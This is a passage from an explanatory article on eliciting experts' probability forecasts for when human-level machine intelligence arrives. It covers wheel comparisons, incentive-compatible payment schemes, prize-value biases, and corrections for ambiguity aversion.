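The interviewer could instead keep the year at 2036 and adjust the wheel until the expert was indifferent, which on this curve would happen at about 43%. Staël von Holstein and Matheson prefer this method because the expert considers only one event, whereas changing the year changes the event. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* also found a slight advantage for fixing the value and varying the probability.

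### Comparing the periods with one another

The expert's three years divide the future into four periods that should each hold 25% of the probability: up to the end of 2031, 2032 to 2038, 2039 to 2055, and after 2055 or never. So far the expert has compared periods only with the wheel, so the interviewer can test the answers by asking the expert to compare two periods directly. One bet pays $1,000 if HLMI becomes feasible from 2032 to 2038, and the other pays the same amount if it is still not feasible at the end of 2055. Both pay out at the end of 2055, and the expert should find them equally attractive.

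If the expert prefers the bet on the period from 2032 to 2038, at least one of the three years is wrong. The interviewer can narrow down the error by asking the expert to compare each of the two periods with a 25% wheel.

| The expert's choice | What to revise |
|---|---|
| 2032–2038 over the wheel | 2031 is too early or 2038 is too late |
| The wheel over 2032–2038 | 2031 is too late or 2038 is too early |
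| "After 2055" over the wheel | 2055 is too early |
| The wheel over "after 2055" | 2055 is too late |

If the expert is indifferent between the wheel and "2032 to 2038" but prefers the wheel to "after 2055", the upper quartile needs revising. That preference contradicts the earlier indifference between the 75% wheel and HLMI by 2055, so the interviewer should show the expert both answers and ask which one to keep. If the expert changes the upper quartile to 2050, the interviewer then asks them to compare "2032 to 2038" with "after 2050". The expert should make the correction, because averaging the answers without asking them produces a curve that nobody believes.

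A dislike of unknown odds can produce this pattern. If the expert discounts the chance of winning every dated bet by a tenth, the three wheels will give the years by which the event has a 28%, 56% and 83% chance of happening, instead of 25%, 50% and 75%. The event then has a 28% chance of falling between 2032 and 2038, and only a 17% chance of falling after 2055. All three years are too late, so moving only the upper quartile would hide the problem.

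For their final check, Staël von Holstein and Matheson instead ask whether the person would rather bet on the range between the quartiles or on everything outside it. After successive halving, this check can't reveal a misplaced median. In the example where the researcher accepted 2042, the two inner periods hold 28% and 22%, which still add up to 50%. Comparing the second period with the fourth does reveal the mistake, because they hold 28% and 22%. Cerroni and colleagues used another check that works here, finding the median a second time by dividing only the range between the quartiles. For our second expert, dividing 2031 to 2055 should give 2038 again.

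A person may pass a check and still give biased answers. Smallcastle's halving answers gave a median of 1,200 units and quartiles of 1,000 and 1,400, and he had no preference between betting inside and outside that range. But in later wheel questions he put 35% below 1,000, and the manual's fitted curve has 65% below 1,400, so the range held only about 30% of the probability. The interviewer concluded that the halving questions had biased his answers towards the middle.

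The interviewer can also check the answers by looking at the shape of the curve. The manual describes a forecast of how many tanks a country would have in use, with 27% between 400 and 600, 17% between 600 and 1,000, and 31% between 1,000 and 1,200. The two outer ranges are each half as wide as the middle one but more likely. That could be a mistake, or the forecaster may believe that the tank will either work only in the desert or work in the tropics as well. Our second expert's answers imply an average chance of HLMI arriving of 5% per year from the start of 2027 through 2031, and 3.6% per year from 2032 through 2038. The interviewer should ask whether the expert really thinks the earlier years are more likely.

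### When the answer may be "never"

Suppose the second expert assigns 10 of the 25 percentage points left for "after 2055" to the possibility that HLMI will never be feasible. The median and quartiles stay the same, but the curve levels off at 90%, so the chance never reaches 95%. The expert will therefore prefer a wheel with a 95% chance of winning to a bet that HLMI will be feasible by any given date, however late.

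An expert who thinks HLMI has only a 90% chance of ever arriving has no 95% year, so a form that requires one will get a false answer. The expert might type an enormous number, as a few ESPAI respondents apparently did, or might assume, without saying so, that HLMI will arrive eventually and give the 95% year on that condition. The expert's actual probability of HLMI by that year would then be 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and the analyst's curve would be almost ten points too high at that point.

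Rewarding experts for honesty doesn't help if the question has no true answer. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) describes a scheme in which the expert names a value, such as a year, and another is then drawn at random. If the drawn year is later, the expert gets a bet that the event will happen by that year. Otherwise, they get a lottery with the stated chance of winning. Naming the true quantile is the best strategy if the cumulative probability curve is rising at that point, as Kiefer assumes. But an expert who gives 10% to "never" has no 95% quantile. When asked for one, they would always prefer the 95% lottery to the bet, and can get it most often by naming the latest year the form allows.

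Halving makes the problem clearer. The interviewer can still divide "after 2055 or never" into two parts of 12.5%, one a stretch of years and the other everything later, including "never". But the second part can't be halved again, because "never" alone makes up 10 of its 12.5 percentage points and the expert will prefer the later side whatever year the interviewer proposes. When the proposed dates keep getting later and later, the interviewer should stop and ask about "never". Staël von Holstein and Matheson describe a similar difficulty with quantities that have only a few possible values, where the interviewer may learn which value the median falls on but can't get an even split. They recommend using the wheel to assign a probability to each outcome.

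The simplest remedy is the Forecasting Research Institute's, which is to ask first how likely the event is by a distant deadline, and then when it will happen. The deadline is needed because nobody can settle a bet on "never". If an expert gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by the deadline, the overall median is the 56% point (0.5/0.9) of the distribution conditional on arrival, and the overall upper quartile is the 83% point (0.75/0.9). Anyone who later fits a curve to the answers has to keep the remaining 10% separate, because most standard curves climb to 100%.

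### What the established protocols ask for

The main protocols differ in the points they ask for, and only the SRI interview relies on gambles.

| Protocol | Order of questions | Quantiles | Gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI interview | Extremes, then wheel questions at chosen values, then halving | Whatever the wheel gives, then 25%, 50% and 75% | Yes, usually for a hypothetical prize |
| SHELF | Plausible range, then median, then quartiles or thirds | 25%, 50% and 75%, or 33%, 50% and 67% | No, experts judge which ranges are equally likely |
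| Cooke's method | Quantiles, both for the real question and for test questions | Usually 5%, 50% and 95% | No, experts state the values directly |

SHELF and the SRI interview differ on when the expert should give the median. Staël von Holstein and Matheson think it generally unwise to start the numerical questions with the median, and use halving mainly to check the wheel answers. In SHELF, the expert gives the median straight after the plausible range. O'Hagan argues that the expert then has one anchor at each end, and that their effects should roughly cancel. That argument looks weaker for AI dates, because the lower end is a few years away and the upper end may be centuries away or missing.

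In SHELF, experts first answer fixed-probabilities questions in private. After a discussion, the facilitator may switch to fixed-values questions, choosing three values and asking the group for probabilities. The group has to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Changing the format stops the experts from simply haggling over their earlier medians.

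Cooke's method asks for quantiles further into the tails, which O'Hagan doubts people can judge. O'Hagan asked some people for a driving time to Heathrow airport that they were 95% confident of beating, and others for one they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but if people treat 95% as meaning "very likely", a 95% quantile contains less information than it appears to. Quartiles don't show how probability is spread within the earliest and latest quarters of the distribution, and a ministry worried about HLMI by 2028 needs that detail for the earliest quarter. For unlikely outcomes, Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest breaking the event into a sequence of more probable steps and judging each step separately.

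No experiment has shown which protocol captures experts' beliefs best. As O'Hagan explains, a proper test would need many real experts, assigned at random to different protocols, and many questions whose answers later became known. For now, each protocol is based on its developers' experience.

They do agree that experts need training or help. An SRI interview usually took 30 to 90 minutes for one quantity, and Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that questionnaires filled in without an interviewer usually lead to serious biases, except with people who already have experience of giving probabilities. When the European food safety agency first tried to elicit probabilities remotely, it emailed the experts detailed written instructions. Their answers showed that they had either not read them or not fully understood them.

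## Paying for honest answers, and prizes that may lose their value

The prizes in the SRI interviews were usually hypothetical. Real money gives people a reason to think harder but, as with chained quantile questions, can also give them a reason to steer the interview. Suppose the researcher who gives HLMI a 60% chance by the end of 2045 goes through the six-choice wheel search, and the interviewer then picks one of the six choices at random and pays it out. Honest choices win the prize 63% of the time. But each answer determines which lottery is offered next, so the researcher can gain by lying. If the researcher pretends to prefer the HLMI bet to the 75% wheel, every later wheel is more than 75% orange, and the chance of winning rises to 74%.

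### Drawing the lottery at random

The economist Edi Karni published a remedy in 2009. The person states a probability *p* for the event. The interviewer then draws a number *r*, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If *r* is below *p*, the person gets the bet on the event. Otherwise they get a lottery that pays the same prize with chance *r*. The stated probability affects which of the two the person gets, but not the value of *r*.

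Write π for what the person really believes. The draw falls below *p* with probability *p*, and the bet then wins with chance π, which contributes *p*π. For draws between *p* and 1 the lottery wins with chance *r*, and adding these up gives ∫ₚ¹ *r* d*r* = (1 − *p*²)/2. The total chance of winning is

*p*π + (1 − *p*²)/2.

Its slope is π − *p*, which is positive when *p* is below π and negative when *p* is above it, so the chance is highest at *p* = π. Someone who believes the event has a 30% chance wins 54.5% of the time by reporting 30% and 52.5% of the time by reporting 50%. The difference comes from draws between 0.3 and 0.5, which occur a fifth of the time. On those draws, someone who reported 50% gets a bet with a 30% chance of winning instead of a lottery that wins 40% of the time on average.

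The utility function doesn't appear in the calculation. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) point out in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* that Karni assumes only that the person has a probability for the event and prefers a higher chance of the larger sum. They show that any scoring rule with bounded payments can pay in chances of winning, as the binarized scoring rule does. In that rule's quadratic form, a misreport lowers the chance of winning by the square of the error, so saying 50% instead of 30% lowers it by 4 percentage points. The same misreport lowers it by half as much in Karni's mechanism.

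Many experimenters find mechanisms of this type hard to explain. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting them as a list of choices between two options. For beliefs, the list would contain every wheel comparison, and the experimenter would pay one row at random. Karni also described a clock version, in which the lottery's chance of winning rises until the person gives up the bet or the clock reaches the drawn number. Hao and Houser (2011) compared Karni's two versions in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*. With enough naïve participants, the clock gave more accurate beliefs, partly because people were more likely to find the best strategy and partly because the clock cut off some naïve answers.

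### Paying for a date

Kiefer's scheme for quantiles uses the same idea but draws a date instead of a chance. Put the possible dates on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the expert names *q* as the α quantile. Draws up to *q* bring the lottery with chance α and later draws bring the bet on the event, so the chance of winning is

α*q* + ∫ₖ¹ *F*(*t*) d*t*, with the integral starting at *k* = *q*.

The slope is α − *F*(*q*), so the best answer is the date at which *F*(*q*) = α. As with the wheel, this holds whatever the expert's attitude to risk. Kiefer shows that this result depends on using a real lottery. If the expert instead received the share α of the prize in cash, only someone who values money in proportion to its amount would name the true quantile. An ordinary scoring rule for probabilities can't elicit the quantile. With the probability fixed at 50%, the payments for "happened" and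 "didn't happen" are fixed too, so the expert does best by naming the earliest or the latest date on the form, whichever makes the larger payment more likely.

The penalty for a wrong date can be tiny. Suppose the interviewer draws a year from 2027 to 2126, and our researcher gives 2045 as the median instead of 2039. The mistake matters only if the draw lands in one of the six years from 2040 to 2045. The researcher then gets a lottery with a 50% chance of winning instead of a bet with an average chance of about 56%. Overall, the chance of winning falls by about a third of a percentage point, which lowers the expected winnings from a $1,000 prize by about $3.50. A narrower range of years would raise the penalty, but it would also reveal to the researcher which dates the interviewer considers reasonable.

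### How people respond to these incentives

Hossain and Okui introduced the binarized scoring rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). Their experiments favoured it over the older quadratic rule, and many economists adopted it. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested whether the rule's incentives themselves make people honest. To know the right answer, they told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn was in play (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and asked them to report it back. The prize was $8. Everyone read that the most accurate guess would give the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 students received different amounts of further detail.

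| What the students knew about the incentives | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only the assurance that accuracy pays | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students who saw the exact chances without a calculator misreported most, and they tended to move their reports towards 50%. Some explained that staying at 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whatever happened. With the calculator, reports no longer tended to move towards 50%, although false reports were still common. In another group, who learned their chances of winning only after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

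Under this rule, people can hedge against the unlikely outcome by reporting a less extreme belief, and doing so only slightly lowers their overall chance of winning. A person who believes 99% and reports 89% raises the chance of winning in the unlikely case from 2% to 21%, and lowers it in the likely case only from 99.99% to 98.79%. Danz and colleagues also dropped the question about beliefs and had 162 people choose among the eleven pairs of lotteries behind the rule. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance, so confusion about how to report a belief can't be the whole explanation.

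The distortion can change a study's conclusions. When the researchers repeated a well-known experiment on competition, men put their chance of winning a tournament about 15 percentage points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. When participants had full details of the incentives, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data and adds no new participants.

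Larger payments don't necessarily improve the answers. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, ran an experiment in Burkina Faso with 301 current and former university students, who judged 30 events involving dice under a quadratic rule. Multiplying the payments by ten pushed the answers further towards 50%. Equally large hypothetical payments gave answers that were less biased but noisier, with more errors in ranking the events. More recently, in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and a mechanism like Karni's with unpaid answers online. They found that the paid methods, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data.

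Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with sharper incentives, such as whether a belief exceeds 30%. A lottery check is a question of this type. If the researcher whose belief is 60% chooses a 50% wheel over the HLMI bet, and the interviewer pays out on that one choice, the mistake lowers the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Reporting 50% under Karni's mechanism lowers it by only half a point. This difference is a good reason to expect better answers from single comparisons, though Danz and colleagues did not test any.

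### When the prize is worth more in one future

Even a person who understands the incentives perfectly will give a biased answer if the prize is worth more to them when the event happens than when it doesn't. The standard analysis is Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), reprinted in a book by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). It compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. All three recover the true belief of people who value money in proportion to its amount. For everyone else, the lottery still works if the person has no other stake in the event, which Kadane and Winkler call the no-stakes condition. The other two methods also need the payments to be very small. All three can fail when people have a stake in the event and don't value money in proportion to its amount.

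The size of the error is easy to derive for the lottery. Let *a* be the utility that the prize adds if the event happens and *b* the utility that it adds if the event doesn't. The bet on the event is worth π*a*. A lottery with chance *q* can pay in either case, so it is worth *q*[π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]. The person is indifferent when

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (*a*/*b*) · π/(1 − π).

The interviewer therefore infers odds equal to the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. Karni's mechanism gives the same odds. Armantier and Treich note that a respondent's stake in the event can distort the answers under both this mechanism and the ordinary lottery.

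An AI researcher can easily have such a stake. Suppose their shares in an AI company would double their wealth if HLMI arrived, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to them once they are twice as rich. Then *a*/*b* is ½. If they believe HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2045, their true odds are 1.5, but the interviewer infers odds of 0.75 from their matching probability of 43%. A colleague who expects to lose their salary if HLMI arrives might value the prize twice as much in that case. With the same 60% belief, their matching probability would be 75%.

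The bias shifts the whole curve. If both bets always pay on the same day and the ratio stays the same in every year, the interviewer would record these dates for people with the same beliefs:

| Wheel | Prize worth the same either way | Worth half as much after HLMI | Worth twice as much after HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2034 | 2037 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2039 | 2048 | 2036 |
| 75% | 2052 | 2079 | 2045 |

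Checking the median by halving, without the wheel, would give the same wrong answer. The shareholder gives HLMI a 67% chance by 2048, but the prize would be worth only half as much to them if HLMI had arrived, so a bet on HLMI by 2048 is as attractive as a bet against it. A smaller prize doesn't help either, since the ratio between its values in the two futures depends on how rich the person will be in each. In the extreme case, someone who thinks money will be useless after HLMI would prefer any wheel with some orange, however little, to a bet on HLMI, and so would appear to give HLMI no chance.

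Armantier and Treich gave some participants a stake in the event by paying them a bonus if it occurred. Those participants reported lower probabilities for most events with a true chance above 25%, and a larger bonus lowered the reports further. The effect was smaller than theory predicted. The experiment used a quadratic rule, so its numbers don't apply to the wheel.

More bets of the usual kind can't separate a person's beliefs from how much money is worth to her in each outcome. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she gives recovery a 90% chance. If it is worth twice as much when he is well enough to share it, she gives recovery an 82% chance. Every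 choice she makes among bets fits both descriptions. Savage recognised the objection and wrote in a letter to Aumann that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, proposed two procedures for people whose stakes in the outcome are hidden from the experimenter. The first assumes that utility has an upper limit. Tsakas objects that its estimate comes close to the person's true belief only as the payments grow enormous, so they would have to be either ruinous or hypothetical. The second works out the person's stakes from other choices before asking about beliefs. This takes a lot of data and covers only monetary stakes, so it would miss a researcher's hope of seeing HLMI.

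### Prizes that pay out decades later

A bet on HLMI by 2045 also doesn't pay out until the end of 2045. At 5% interest, $1,000 paid then is worth about $400 at the end of 2026. Under Karni's mechanism, an expert whose report is 20 points wrong loses 2% of the prize, or about $8 in today's money. The loss is less than $1 for a bet that settles in 2090, and few experts would think for an extra hour to avoid losses this small.

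If both bets pay on the same day, delay alone doesn't bias the comparison, but doubts about the payer can. Suppose the researcher is sure of being paid in a world without HLMI, but thinks there is only an 80% chance that the organisation will survive to pay in a world with it. Then *a*/*b* is 0.8, and a belief of 60% shows up as 55%.

One way around both problems is to pay in advance. The researcher receives a sum today and repays $1,000 at the end of 2045 if HLMI isn't feasible by then. The value of money after HLMI no longer affects the answer, because the researcher repays nothing if HLMI arrives in time. But the smallest sum the researcher would accept depends on more than how likely they think HLMI is. A researcher who sees a 40% chance of having to repay, and who values a dollar in 2045 as much as a dollar today, would want at least $400. At 5% interest, $158 is enough, and an interviewer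 who ignored interest would conclude that the researcher gave HLMI an 84% chance rather than 60%. The interviewer would also have to know how the researcher feels about risk, and would need some way to collect the debt nineteen years later.

### Bets on a related event

Tsakas proposes betting on a second event, a proxy, that is related to the first but that the person doesn't care about once the first is settled. For the paralysed man, the proxy is whether a drug trial gave him the real drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he recovered, she doesn't mind which he took. If a bet on the drug counts only if he recovers, money is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, so its value cancels out. The same is true of bets that count only if he doesn't recover. Together, the bets give her probability that he took the real drug if he recovers and if he doesn't. For a yes/no event,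 these two probabilities are enough to identify her belief about his recovery, according to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an earlier version of the paper.

For HLMI, suppose a foundation tosses a coin to decide whether to fund a large computing project and keeps the result secret. The researcher thinks there is a 52% chance that the project was funded if HLMI arrives by 2045, and a 47% chance if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each case, the two figures must average 50%, so the probability of HLMI by 2045 is (50 − 47)/(52 − 47), or 60%. But a small change in the answers can change the result a lot. If the researcher says 48% instead of 47%, it drops to 50%. A proxy with a stronger influence on HLMI would make the result less sensitive, but it's hard to think of one that a researcher would have no feelings about. The bets also can't settle before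 2045.

To avoid the long wait, the interviewer could pay for a forecast of whether a nearer milestone will be reached by 2028, when the prize will probably be worth much the same whether or not it is, and use that forecast to estimate the chance of HLMI. Suppose the researcher gives the milestone a 30% chance, and gives HLMI by 2045 an 80% chance if the milestone is reached and 50% if it isn't. The overall probability of HLMI by 2045 is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 59%. Only the 30% comes from a question that the interviewer can score in time, so the payment rewards accuracy only on that number. A 10-point error in it would change the result by just 3 points, whereas 10-point errors in the same direction in both of the other numbers would change it by 10.

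### Paying for predictions of other people's answers

A panel can also pay its members immediately if the payment depends on what the other members say. The simplest version rewards each expert for predicting the panel's median. This encourages experts to think about the evidence others have seen, but not to reveal a belief they know is unusual. An expert whose own median is 2039, and who expects the panel to settle on 2050, earns most by answering 2050. If everyone does this, the panel can agree on a familiar date that few of its members believe is right.

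In the psychologist Dražen Prelec's "truth serum" of 2004, each expert gives their own answer, for example whether HLMI will be feasible by 2045, and predicts what share of the others will answer yes. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so each expects the group to underestimate how common their honest answer is. Sandroni and Shmaya show that a version with bounded scores can also reward experts with chances of winning a prize.

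Under the serum, honesty earns an expert the most only if the other experts are honest too and all of them started from the same prior beliefs. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) looks for payments that work whatever the shared prior is, but still assumes that there is one. That assumption may fail for HLMI, because people who disagree about it may have disagreed before they saw any evidence. Tests of the serum are of little help, because most of them simply told people that honesty would earn the most. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it has better experimental support than the serum itself.

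For dates as far off as HLMI, a hypothetical prize is probably the most practical choice, because nobody has to wait for it or collect a debt. The interviewer can ask the expert to imagine a prize that arrives on the same day for both bets, comes from a payer who can't fail, and is equally welcome whether or not machines can do every job. But nothing forces the expert to imagine this properly or think hard, and the noisier answers in Armantier and Treich suggest that some people won't. Repeating comparisons can reduce the noise, but a shareholder who can't set aside what HLMI would do to their savings will give the same biased answer each time, so the interviewer should ask about such stakes before the first bet.

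## When people prefer known chances to unknown ones

Even if the prize keeps its value, a dislike of unknown odds (ambiguity aversion) can make a person's matching probability lower than their belief. This dislike may sometimes also mean that the person has no exact probability in mind.

### Ellsberg's two urns

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. A person chooses an urn, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it is red. Most people choose the first urn, and they also choose it when black is the winning colour.

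If *r* is the person's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, choosing the known urn when red wins implies that *r* is less than ½. Choosing it when black wins implies that 1 − *r* is less than ½, so *r* is more than ½. No number satisfies both conditions. Caution about money can't explain the choices, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately. He tried the problem on leading economists and statisticians. Some, including Paul Samuelson, chose consistently with a single probability. Others, including Savage himself, broke Savage's axioms and kept to their choices after seeing that they had done so. A minority preferred the *unknown* urn for both colours, which breaks the axioms just as clearly.

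### The same preference in a lottery check

Suppose a third expert compares a 50% wheel with a bet that HLMI will be feasible by the end of 2038, and prefers the wheel. On the usual reading, the expert's median is later than that date. The interviewer then offers the opposite bet, which pays if HLMI is not feasible by the end of 2038. The expert prefers the wheel again, which implies a median earlier than that date. The two answers contradict each other, but the interviewer can discover this only by asking both questions.

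To expose the problem with the complement test, the interviewer finds one matching probability for the event and another for the event not happening. If both reflect only belief, they must sum to 1, because one of the two bets is certain to win. Suppose this expert's matching probabilities are 0.40 for HLMI by 2038 and 0.45 for no HLMI by then. They sum to 0.85, a shortfall of 0.15.

If ambiguity aversion lowers both numbers by the same amount *d*, the interviewer can recover the belief *p*:

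- 0.40 = *p* − *d*
- 0.45 = (1 − *p*) − *d*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *p* = (1 + 0.40 − 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Adding them gives *d* = (1 − 0.40 − 0.45)/2 = 0.075. The expert gives HLMI by 2038 a 47.5% chance, and both matching probabilities are 7.5 points too low.

A reduction of this size can move a date by years. Suppose the expert's true median is 2039 and their curve rises by 2.5 percentage points a year around 2038. The expert won't accept a bet on HLMI in place of the 50% wheel until the chance of HLMI reaches 57.5%, in 2042. If the interviewer uses bets against HLMI instead, the expert is indifferent between the bet and the wheel at 2036. For any date in between, the expert prefers the wheel to either bet. Successive halving, which doesn't use the wheel, would give 2039.

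This correction assumes that the two reductions are equal. They would be unequal if the expert thought there was a 15% chance that the judges would never agree on whether HLMI had arrived, so that neither bet would pay. That doubt would multiply each bet's chance of winning by 0.85, and the belief would be 0.40/0.85, or 47.1%. The two corrections give similar results here because the belief is close to 50%. With answers of 0.05 and 0.80, which have the same shortfall, adding half the shortfall gives 12.5% and dividing by 0.85 gives 5.9%.

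### Weighting that depends on the source

People also distort chances they know exactly, often treating small ones as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. When people compare an event with a wheel, the distortion cancels out if it is the same for both, but not if it depends on the source of uncertainty, meaning the mechanism that produces the events, such as an urn, a stock market or the weather.

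A person gives a known chance *q* the weight *w*(*q*) and a belief *p* about source *s* the weight *w*ₛ(*p*). They are indifferent between betting on the two when *w*(*q*) = *w*ₛ(*p*), so the matching probability *q* equals *p* only where the two functions are equal. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) prove in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* that the matching probability captures exactly this difference between the functions, so the interviewer doesn't need to measure either one separately.

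Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, measured both functions for 67 students. Two urns each held eight balls. The known urn had one ball of each of eight colours, while in the unknown urn some colours might appear several times and others not at all. The students treated the colours in the unknown urn as equally likely, so a bet on any one colour had a subjective probability of 12.5%. The table gives the median weights. It also gives the known chance that carries the same weight as the bet on the unknown urn, found by linear interpolation between the measured points.

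| Probability of winning | Weight, known urn | Weight, unknown urn | Implied matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 87.5% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 80% |

When the probability was 12.5%, the students overweighted both urns equally, so the distortion cancels out in a comparison between them. At 87.5%, they gave the unknown urn much less weight than the known one, so a wheel comparison would understate their belief by about 8 points. The difference between the urns was statistically significant only for probabilities above 50%.

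### How large the effect is

Dimmock and colleagues measured matching probabilities in a representative panel of Dutch households. Their main sample was 666 adults, who each had a chance of playing one of their choices for €15. Participants chose between a box with known proportions of coloured balls and a box with unknown proportions. The computer then changed the proportions in the known box up to five times to find the point where they were indifferent between the two.

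| Chance of winning, unknown box | First chose the known box | First chose the unknown box | Mean matching probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.5% | 49.4% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 68.3% | 22.1% | 40% | 39% |
| 90% | 53.2% | 35.3% | 69% | 89% |

At 50%, the result matches Ellsberg's. At 10%, more people preferred the unknown box, so ambiguity aversion isn't universal. On average, the answers moved towards fifty-fifty. Dimmock and colleagues call this insensitivity, because the answers respond too little to changes in likelihood. But the medians at 10% and 90% are almost exactly right, so the means there reflect large deviations by some participants.

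The simple correction fails when people are insensitive to likelihood, overvaluing unlikely events and undervaluing likely ones. For an event with a 10% chance and its complement, the mean answers were 0.22 and 0.69, so the correction gives (1 + 0.22 − 0.69)/2, or 26.5%. That is more than 16 points too high, even though the answers sum to 0.91, which is closer to 1 than our expert's 0.85. The complement test can detect a general dislike of unknown odds, but the errors caused by insensitivity partly cancel in the sum.

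It would also lead an interviewer to record a much wider forecast than the respondent holds. The researcher from the first example, who has a median of 2039 and quartiles of 2034 and 2052, might respond to unknown odds like the average Dutch participant. The researcher would then find a 25% wheel as attractive as a bet on HLMI by about 2032, and a 50% wheel as attractive as a bet on HLMI by about 2045. They would still prefer a 75% wheel to a bet on HLMI by 2090, which they consider 90% likely.

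Results for real events are less uniform. In a 2016 draft of *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, a paper that appeared in 2018, Baillon, Huang and colleagues asked 104 students in Rotterdam to bet €20 on how the Amsterdam stock index would move during the experiment, and analysed the answers of 99. In the group without time pressure, the matching probabilities for an event and its complement initially summed to about 1.07 on average, which suggests a slight preference for the unknown odds, though the result was only marginally significant. Baillon and colleagues suggest that a real stock index gives people less reason than an urn to suspect a trick.

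People differed consistently in their aversion to ambiguity. Those who were averse in the first half of the experiment were usually averse in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.76 in the group without time pressure. An interviewer therefore has to test each expert, because a correction based on the group average would make some answers worse. Limiting each choice to 25 seconds raised the insensitivity index from 0.15 to 0.34, where 0 means full sensitivity and 1 means none, but did not change ambiguity aversion.

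Hypothetical prizes are the practical choice for questions about HLMI, but they may hide part of the effect. In the Dutch panel, the average shortfall from 1 was 0.12 with real prizes and 0.07 with hypothetical prizes. Participants with little education accounted for almost all of this difference, so the difference may be smaller among AI researchers. Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant differences between sources when the prizes were hypothetical, but those answers were noisier.

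Noise alone can make a single pair of answers fail the test. Dimmock and colleagues found each person's matching probability for the 50% bet, then raised the known chance by a fifth. This should have made the known box clearly better, but 20% of people still chose the unknown box. When the researchers lowered the known chance by a fifth instead, 34% still chose the known box. A programming error had made some of these choices too similar to the original ones, which explains part of the inconsistency. An interviewer who gets a sum of 0.85 should repeat both searches before correcting the answers.

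### Correcting for insensitivity with three periods

An interviewer can't tell from one pair of bets whether a person is insensitive, but can tell from bets on three events. Baillon and colleagues choose three events, exactly one of which must happen, and have people bet on each event and then against each one. They average the matching probabilities for the three bets on the events, and do the same for the three bets against them. Whatever the person believes, the chances of winning average 1/3 for the first set and 2/3 for the second, so the two averages should differ by 1/3, and a smaller difference reveals insensitivity.

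Suppose an expert gives HLMI a 25% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance of arriving from 2032 to 2055, and a 25% chance of arriving later or never. The expert's matching probability is always 0.10 plus 0.7 times the belief.

| Period | Bet on it | Bet against it | Simple correction | Correction for both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 27.5% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| 2032–2055 | 45% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
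| After 2055 or never | 27.5% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 25% |

The simple corrections add up to 115%, which tells the interviewer that the reductions weren't equal. The averages of the first two columns are 33.3% and 56.7%. They differ by 23.3 points, which is 0.7 of the 33.3 points expected from someone fully sensitive. Dividing by this 0.7 gives a better correction:

*p* = ½ + (*m*(on) − *m*(against)) / (2 × 0.7),

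where *m* stands for the matching probability. For the first period this is ½ − 0.35/1.4, or 25%.

This correction needs six wheel searches instead of one, and it assumes a straight-line relation between belief and matching probability. The line fits worst for probabilities near 0% and 100%. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021), which extends the method beyond three events, recommends events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) reports an experiment in which people overweighted very unlikely events, and did so more when the events stood alone than when they were part of larger ones. For this reason, a lottery check on the 5% quantile for HLMI would probably give too early a year.

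### A mistake to correct, or no single probability

Correcting the numbers makes sense only if the expert has a probability to recover. Abdellaoui and colleagues assume that people have one. On their account, someone who prefers the known urn can still believe that red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, but they give a 50% chance from the unknown urn less weight than the same chance from the known one. Ellsberg's contradiction arises only if the weighting must be the same for both urns.

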